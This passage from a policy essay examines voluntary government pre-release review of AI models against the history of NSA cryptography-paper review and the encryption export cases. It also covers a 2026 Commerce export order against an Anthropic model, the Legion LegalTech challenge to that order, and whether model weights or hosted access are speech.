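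Outside audit helped after Dual_EC, when NIST released emails, meeting notes and its memorandum with the NSA. But the audit came eight years after NIST published the standard, and only because of a leak. Auditors of the AI scheme would need to examine the agencies as well as the companies, on a regular schedule. An article in ProMarket proposes scoring agency decisions against an agreed index of capture, but concedes that there are too few suitable measures and too few unbiased auditors to apply them.

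| Suspicion | Evidence for capture | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Large companies shaped the framework | Officials changed a term at a company's request and recorded no security reason | Drafts show officials refusing terms that would have favoured the invited companies |
| The NSA sets the threshold to suit itself | Covered models are useful for spying but no more dangerous than others | A separate team with clearance reaches the same decisions |
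| Officials favour their friends as partners | Refused organisations match accepted ones except in their political or business ties | Acceptance follows published criteria |
| The June order punished Anthropic | Messages link the order to the earlier dispute | Dated records show that officials tested rival models the same way and found less danger |

Some of this evidence would be easy to collect. Suppose 100 water companies meet the published criteria for early access, half of them in states that voted for the president. If officials accepted 45 of the 50 companies in those states and only 25 of the other 50, the difference would be very unlikely to be due to chance. Officials would have to explain it, though they might have a good reason, such as weaker security at the companies they refused.

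The evidence about motives is in private messages and classified files. The inspectors general of the Commerce Department and the NSA can examine both and report to Congress. They could begin with the June order, because it involved only two letters and a small group of officials who made their decisions in less than three weeks.

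## Does voluntary review stay voluntary, and what do courts allow?

The NSA has run a voluntary review before, inviting cryptographers to submit unpublished papers starting in 1981. A member of the group that designed the arrangement warned that it could become compulsory, but it never did. With AI, by contrast, the Commerce Department required a licence for one company's models ten days after the president signed an order that disclaimed licensing. No court appears to have decided whether the department had that power.

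### The cryptography papers

In July 1977 an NSA employee named Joseph Meyer wrote to the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), which had published important papers on encryption and was about to hold a symposium. Meyer warned that arms-export rules covered encryption, and that the IEEE and its authors might face prosecution. *Voluntary Restraints on Research with National Security Implications* (Wallerstein 1982) notes that Meyer gave only a home address, and that a Senate committee found he had written the letter on his own initiative. But the NSA's internal history records that Meyer had already been pushing the idea inside the agency.

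The letter had no legal force, but it changed what researchers did. Ronald Rivest of MIT had just invented RSA encryption with Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman. On the advice of MIT's lawyers, he stopped mailing copies of their paper for a while (Landau, *Primes, Codes and the National Security Agency*). Stanford's lawyer told Martin Hellman that publishing was legal, but that if a court found him guilty, the university couldn't go to jail for him. At a symposium that October, Hellman presented the work of two students while they stood beside him on stage (Corrigan-Gibbs 2014). The lawyer thought a tenured professor could cope with a long court case better than the students could. Hellman had earlier asked the NSA which topics to avoid, but its staff would not tell him.

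Bobby Inman became the agency's director at almost the same time as Meyer sent the letter. A panel of senior staff offered him three choices: do nothing, seek a law, or persuade researchers to cooperate. He sought a law first. The agency's draft bill would have created a board that could restrict sensitive cryptographic information for up to five years, and anyone who defied it could have faced up to five years in prison. The Carter administration wanted to loosen the Pentagon's controls, and the bill failed. Inman then turned to the universities, and in 1980 the American Council on Education, an association of universities, set up the nine-member Public Cryptography Study Group.

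The group considered compulsory review and rejected it. Its members had no security clearances, so they could not judge how much secrecy the NSA needed, and they thought researchers would cooperate more readily with a voluntary system. Under the plan they recommended in 1981, authors could send a manuscript to the NSA when they sent it to a journal. The agency would return it promptly and explain, as far as it could, any changes it wanted. An author who disagreed could go to a committee of five, two chosen by the NSA's director and three by the president's science adviser. Neither authors nor publishers had to take part or follow the advice. Authors were still under some pressure to consent, because Inman had warned that the agency might seek legislation if the two sides could not agree.

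George Davida, whose invention the government had briefly put under a secrecy order, was the only member to dissent. He argued that nobody could reliably separate basic research from knowledge about working systems, that a voluntary system could lead to a compulsory one, and that the NSA could cite the group's report when it asked for more control. He also thought companies' lack of good encryption was a greater danger than publication. The NSA, he wrote, should do its job the old-fashioned way and "stay ahead of others". A National Science Foundation (NSF) panel sided with him that July, calling the review unnecessary and unprecedented.

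By Wallerstein's count, the NSA had handled about 46 papers by 1982 and had found a security problem in two, which it settled with the authors. Landau's *Zero Knowledge and the Department of Defense* gives a 1982 figure of 35 papers, also with changes to two. By January 1988 authors had submitted more than 500 papers, but the agency no longer gave exact figures and said only that it had asked for changes in "a small number". If the early rate had held, the number would be between 20 and 30. At least one researcher left work unpublished at the NSA's request.

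These counts cover only people who chose to submit, so they would miss any author who expected trouble and didn't. The NSA also worried that a "blockbuster" paper would be published without review, and it disliked seeing manuscripts only when journals already had them.

Review was voluntary for authors in general, but researchers who depended on federal grants had less choice because some grants required a similar review. In December 1980 the NSF approved a grant for Adleman on condition that he hold back any potentially classifiable results for up to 60 days while officials reviewed them. MIT objected to the wording, and the NSF negotiated a different version before it funded Rivest in September 1981.

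Accounts conflict on whether the scheme ended. Inman told Corrigan-Gibbs that it lasted about a decade and then "fell apart" as the uses of cryptography multiplied. But the National Research Council's *A Brief History of Cryptography Policy* (1996) describes it as still in effect, with few requests for changes and no apparent lasting harm to research. Both could be right if the NSA never formally closed the scheme but authors gradually stopped sending papers.

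Davida's fear did not come true, probably more because of law, politics and the NSA's own interests than because of the scheme's design. The Justice Department had advised that the arms rules were unconstitutional insofar as they required private scientists to get permission to disclose their ideas. Congress had shown no wish to pass Inman's bill, so an author who declined review had little to fear from the NSA. The agency also benefited from researchers' goodwill since, as Landau points out, it is much easier to follow the competition if they send you their papers. In January 1987 the Army obtained a secrecy order on work that Shamir and two Israeli colleagues had already presented at conferences. Researchers alerted the NSA, the Patent Office lifted the order within two days, and Shamir publicly thanked the NSA for its help.

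Export controls on encryption software, however, remained compulsory throughout, and researchers eventually went to court over them.

### What refusal might cost a developer

Inman had no quick way to punish a researcher who ignored him, but the Commerce Department showed in June 2026 that it could get an AI model taken off the market in one evening.

Two weeks later OpenAI released its new models to a small group of partners, at the government's request. Mayer Brown, which does not name the company, quotes its explanation that this "short-term step" was the best route to a wider release while the company helped officials design a repeatable process. By July the White House was approving both companies' partner lists, through a programme that Constantin identifies as Gold Eagle.

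Critics who doubt that consent is voluntary can point to a second threat, the loss of government business. Defense officials designated Anthropic a supply chain risk after its chief executive refused to let Claude be used for autonomous weapons or for surveillance of Americans. The label stops the Pentagon's suppliers from using Claude. OPB's *Anthropic sues the Trump administration over 'supply chain risk' label* (2026) reports the company's claim that the government was retaliating against it for its views on AI safety. The dispute shows that officials can penalize a company for a refusal, but it concerned military use of a model rather than testing before release, so it doesn't show that they would penalize a developer for declining a review.

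The terms on which Commerce lifted the June controls are more direct evidence. GovCon Wire lists pre-release access first among Anthropic's commitments, and Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose a licence requirement if the company failed to keep them. Anthropic's participation is therefore no longer entirely voluntary. *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) calls the settlement a "fragile truce".

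The threat of a shutdown can persuade developers to join voluntary review even if officials seldom carry it out. Suppose that each day of shutdown after launch harms a developer as much as five days' delay before it, because customers have already built products on the model. A 19-day shutdown, about as long as Fable 5's, would then do as much harm as 95 days' delay. If review meant a full 30-day wait but removed the risk entirely, the developer would do better to take part whenever it put the chance of a shutdown above about 32 per cent. If it expected a shutdown to last 90 days, that threshold would fall below 7 per cent. The five-to-one ratio is invented, but the calculation shows why an open-ended order frightens companies more than a short one.

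Developers can also come under pressure to join without any threats. The law firm Ropes & Gray expects the framework to become a standard of care if most developers join, and a company that stays out may look careless. An insurer or a large customer could then demand participation even if officials did not.

Defenders of the scheme reply that developers benefit from cooperating. A company learns before launch whether its model is covered, and hears about weaknesses privately while it can still fix them. Officials who have already tested a model should also be less easily alarmed by a late-night call from another company. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic have both pressed the administration to codify a review process, and that they dislike case-by-case decisions. This suggests they object more to not knowing the rules than to review itself. When Anthropic switched its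 models off, it asked for "a statutory process that is transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

There is also some evidence that a company can decline. Meta had no testing agreement with CAISI in May 2026, and there is no public sign that the government punished it. But those agreements predate the order, and Meta may not have had a model that worried anyone. No developer is publicly known to have refused a request under the order itself, but that could be because developers are content to comply or because they are afraid to refuse. Officials could make this clearer by publishing how many developers they asked, how many refused, and what action any agency took in the following year against those that refused.

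American courts sometimes find that supposedly voluntary cooperation was coerced. In *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963), a Rhode Island commission had sent book distributors lists of objectionable books, thanked them in advance for their cooperation and mentioned that it could recommend prosecution. Police officers then visited to ask what the distributors had done. The Supreme Court treated this as unconstitutional censorship, although the commission had no power to ban anything. In *NRA v. Vullo* (2024), the court unanimously let the National Rifle Association pursue a claim that a New York regulator had pressed insurers to drop it because of its advocacy. An AI developer could use these rulings if officials linked a penalty to its refusal of pre-release review, but it would also have to show that the penalty restricted speech.

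### Bernstein, Junger and Karn

A prior restraint is a government ban on speech before it takes place. American courts presume such bans unconstitutional, partly because a speaker who is punished afterwards has at least been heard. In 1971 the Supreme Court refused to stop newspapers from printing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War. The presumption is strong, but in 1979 a judge temporarily barred a magazine, *The Progressive*, from publishing an article on how hydrogen bombs work, even though its author had used public sources. The National Research Council notes that the ban ended after a newspaper printed similar information.

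A rule that people need a licence before they speak is also a prior restraint. In *Freedman v. Maryland*, a 1965 film censorship case, the Supreme Court held that the censor must decide within a short, fixed time and bear the burden of going to court, and that a judge must review the decision promptly. Export licensing does not reliably meet any of these requirements, so three programmers' cases depended largely on whether code counts as speech.

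Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student at Berkeley, wanted to publish Snuffle, an encryption program he had written. The State Department told him he needed an arms-export licence. A federal trial judge ruled for him, and in May 1999 an appeals court in San Francisco agreed by two votes to one. The majority held that cryptographers use source code to express scientific ideas, and that the licensing rules gave officials almost unlimited discretion. The rules set no firm deadline once an application reached the president, and they allowed no meaningful review by a court. The majority stressed that its ruling applied only to source code. It did not decide the status of object code or treat all software as expression.

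That September the court withdrew the ruling so that a larger panel of its judges could rehear the case. The rehearing never took place because the government relaxed the rules in January 2000. The trial court dismissed what was left of the case in 2003. The appeal ruling is therefore not binding precedent, although people still cite *Bernstein* as the case that established code as speech.

*Junger v. Daley* is narrower and still stands. Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to post encryption programs on his website for a course. Officials would let him export a printed chapter containing code but required a licence for the same code in electronic form. In April 2000 a federal appeals court held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. It also held that a program's function matters when judges decide how far the government may regulate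 it. The court left the export rules in place and sent the case back for the trial judge to consider the new ones. The ruling binds courts in Ohio, Michigan, Kentucky and Tennessee, but not in California, where OpenAI and Anthropic are based, or in Washington.

Philip Karn, an engineer, asked the State Department to let him export the textbook *Applied Cryptography* and a disk of source code printed in it. The department cleared the book but classed the disk as a munition. In 1996 a trial judge in Washington ruled against him. The judge assumed for the sake of argument that the code was speech, but held that the rule was aimed at the danger of foreigners using encryption, not at Karn's ideas. The judge also held that the arms-export law barred courts from reviewing the decision to put the disk on the Munitions List. An appeals court sent the case back to the trial court in 1997, after licensing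 had moved to the Commerce Department, without deciding the constitutional question.

### Why export decisions seldom reach a judge

Congress has kept most export decisions out of ordinary court review since the Export Control Act of 1949, which largely exempted export rulemaking from judicial review and public comment. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 continues this policy by exempting the Commerce Department's export functions from the parts of the Administrative Procedure Act that normally let people ask a judge to set aside a federal decision as arbitrary or badly explained.

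The usual justification is that export decisions involve foreign policy and secret intelligence, which judges are poorly placed to weigh, and that officials may have to act before a shipment leaves. This reasoning makes sense for a crate of missile parts at a port but is less persuasive for an order that lasts nearly three weeks and takes a service away from its American users.

Courts can still hear two kinds of challenge to an export order. One is that the order violates the Constitution, which is why Bernstein and Junger relied on free speech. The other is that officials acted wholly outside the powers Congress gave them, but judges accept that argument only in clear cases. A company that merely thinks an order was unreasonable has almost no recourse outside the Commerce Department.

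### Legion LegalTech v. United States

On 23 June 2026 Legion LegalTech, an American customer of Anthropic that makes software for drafting legal documents and managing cases, challenged the order in federal court in Washington. MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026) reports that Legion said it had a contractual right to use Fable 5 and that the model was integral to its platform. Legion employs developers who work from Canada, so it could not have kept its whole team on the model even if Anthropic had been able to sort users by nationality. The Next Web (2026) reports that Legion asked the judge to vacate the order and signalled that it would seek an injunction against enforcing it.

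Legion argues in its complaint that the order exceeded the government's authority under the 2018 Act and the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, an older law used for many sanctions. It also argues that no existing export category covers access to a model that runs on its developer's computers. TechRadar's *'Way out of line'* quotes a passage in which Legion says Anthropic acted only "under threat of enforcement consequences". Legion has to show that the government caused its loss, even though Anthropic itself switched off the model.

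The government could answer that the 2018 Act leaves the judge no ordinary power to vacate an export order. Legion would then have to show that Commerce plainly exceeded the statute. The three BIS opinions on cloud computing give Legion a reasonable case, but they addressed other facts.

Seven days after Legion sued, Commerce withdrew the controls. In the announcement quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, Lutnick based the decision on the risks the models "now" presented, and did not concede that the department had lacked the power to act. Courts normally dismiss a case once there is nothing left for them to stop. But in *FBI v. Fikre* (2024), the Supreme Court let a man continue his suit after the government took him off the No Fly List, because the government had not shown that it wouldn't put him back on. Legion could make the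 same argument, and Lutnick's warning about reimposing the licence requirement would support it.

No ruling in the case appears to have been reported by early December. Unless a judge rules on the merits, Commerce keeps a power that no court has confirmed or rejected, which may be more useful to it than a clear but narrower power.

### Are model parameters or hosted access speech?

None of the source-code cases covers an AI model. Courts may rule differently on a model's parameters, often called weights, and on an online service.

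| What the government restricts | Argument that it is speech | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| A paper or source code about a model | Scientists and programmers use it to exchange ideas, as in *Junger* | A serious danger could still justify a narrow limit |
| A model's parameters | Researchers publish them so that others can study and alter the model | Nobody can read billions of numbers as a programmer reads source code |
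| Hosted access | Users receive information and write with the model's help, and the developer shapes its answers | The rule may be aimed at what the model can do, such as break into computers |

Parameters resemble object code more than source code, because people mostly run them. But publishing them also makes research possible, and an expert can learn something by examining them. Even if a court agreed that publishing parameters is speech, the developer might still lose. In 2001 a federal appeals court in New York accepted that a program for unlocking copy-protected DVDs was speech, but still upheld an order against posting it because the law targeted what the program did.

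A judge who followed that approach would ask whether the restriction served an important interest other than suppressing ideas, and whether it burdened much more speech than necessary. Preventing cyberattacks is clearly important. But a ban on publishing one model would be hard to defend if a Chinese model with the same abilities were already free to download. The injunction against *The Progressive* ended when similar information came out elsewhere, so a court might well consider whether similar models are available abroad.

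The law on hosted access is even less settled. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida, in a lawsuit over a teenager's death, declined at an early stage to hold that a chatbot's output was speech. A user who asks for help with a pamphlet has a stronger free-speech claim than one who asks for working attack code, but the June order restricted every use by every foreign person. That breadth would be the order's weakest point in a free-speech case brought by Americans who lost access.

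### What would settle the question

The most useful ruling would be on whether using a model online is an export under the 2018 Act. If an appeals court decided that it isn't, Commerce could not repeat the June order against a hosted service without a new law, and a developer could decline a review with less fear. Commerce would still have a good argument for controlling transfers of parameters abroad. Congress could extend export controls to online use by passing the Remote Access Security Act, but that would not settle the free-speech question.

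A ruling on speech would need a different plaintiff. The best candidate would be a researcher whom officials had forbidden to publish a model's parameters, as they forbade Bernstein to publish Snuffle, and who kept the case going even if officials changed the rules. Only the Supreme Court could settle the question for the whole country.

Congress could also replace the voluntary scheme with binding duties, as the FRONTIER Act would. Or it could keep the scheme voluntary and pass a short statute forbidding agencies to treat a refusal as grounds for an export order or the loss of a contract. Officials would object that a developer shouldn't benefit from hiding a dangerous model. To meet that objection, the statute could let officials act on evidence about the model itself. It could also end any emergency restriction after 14 days unless a judge with access to the classified evidence agreed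 to extend it.
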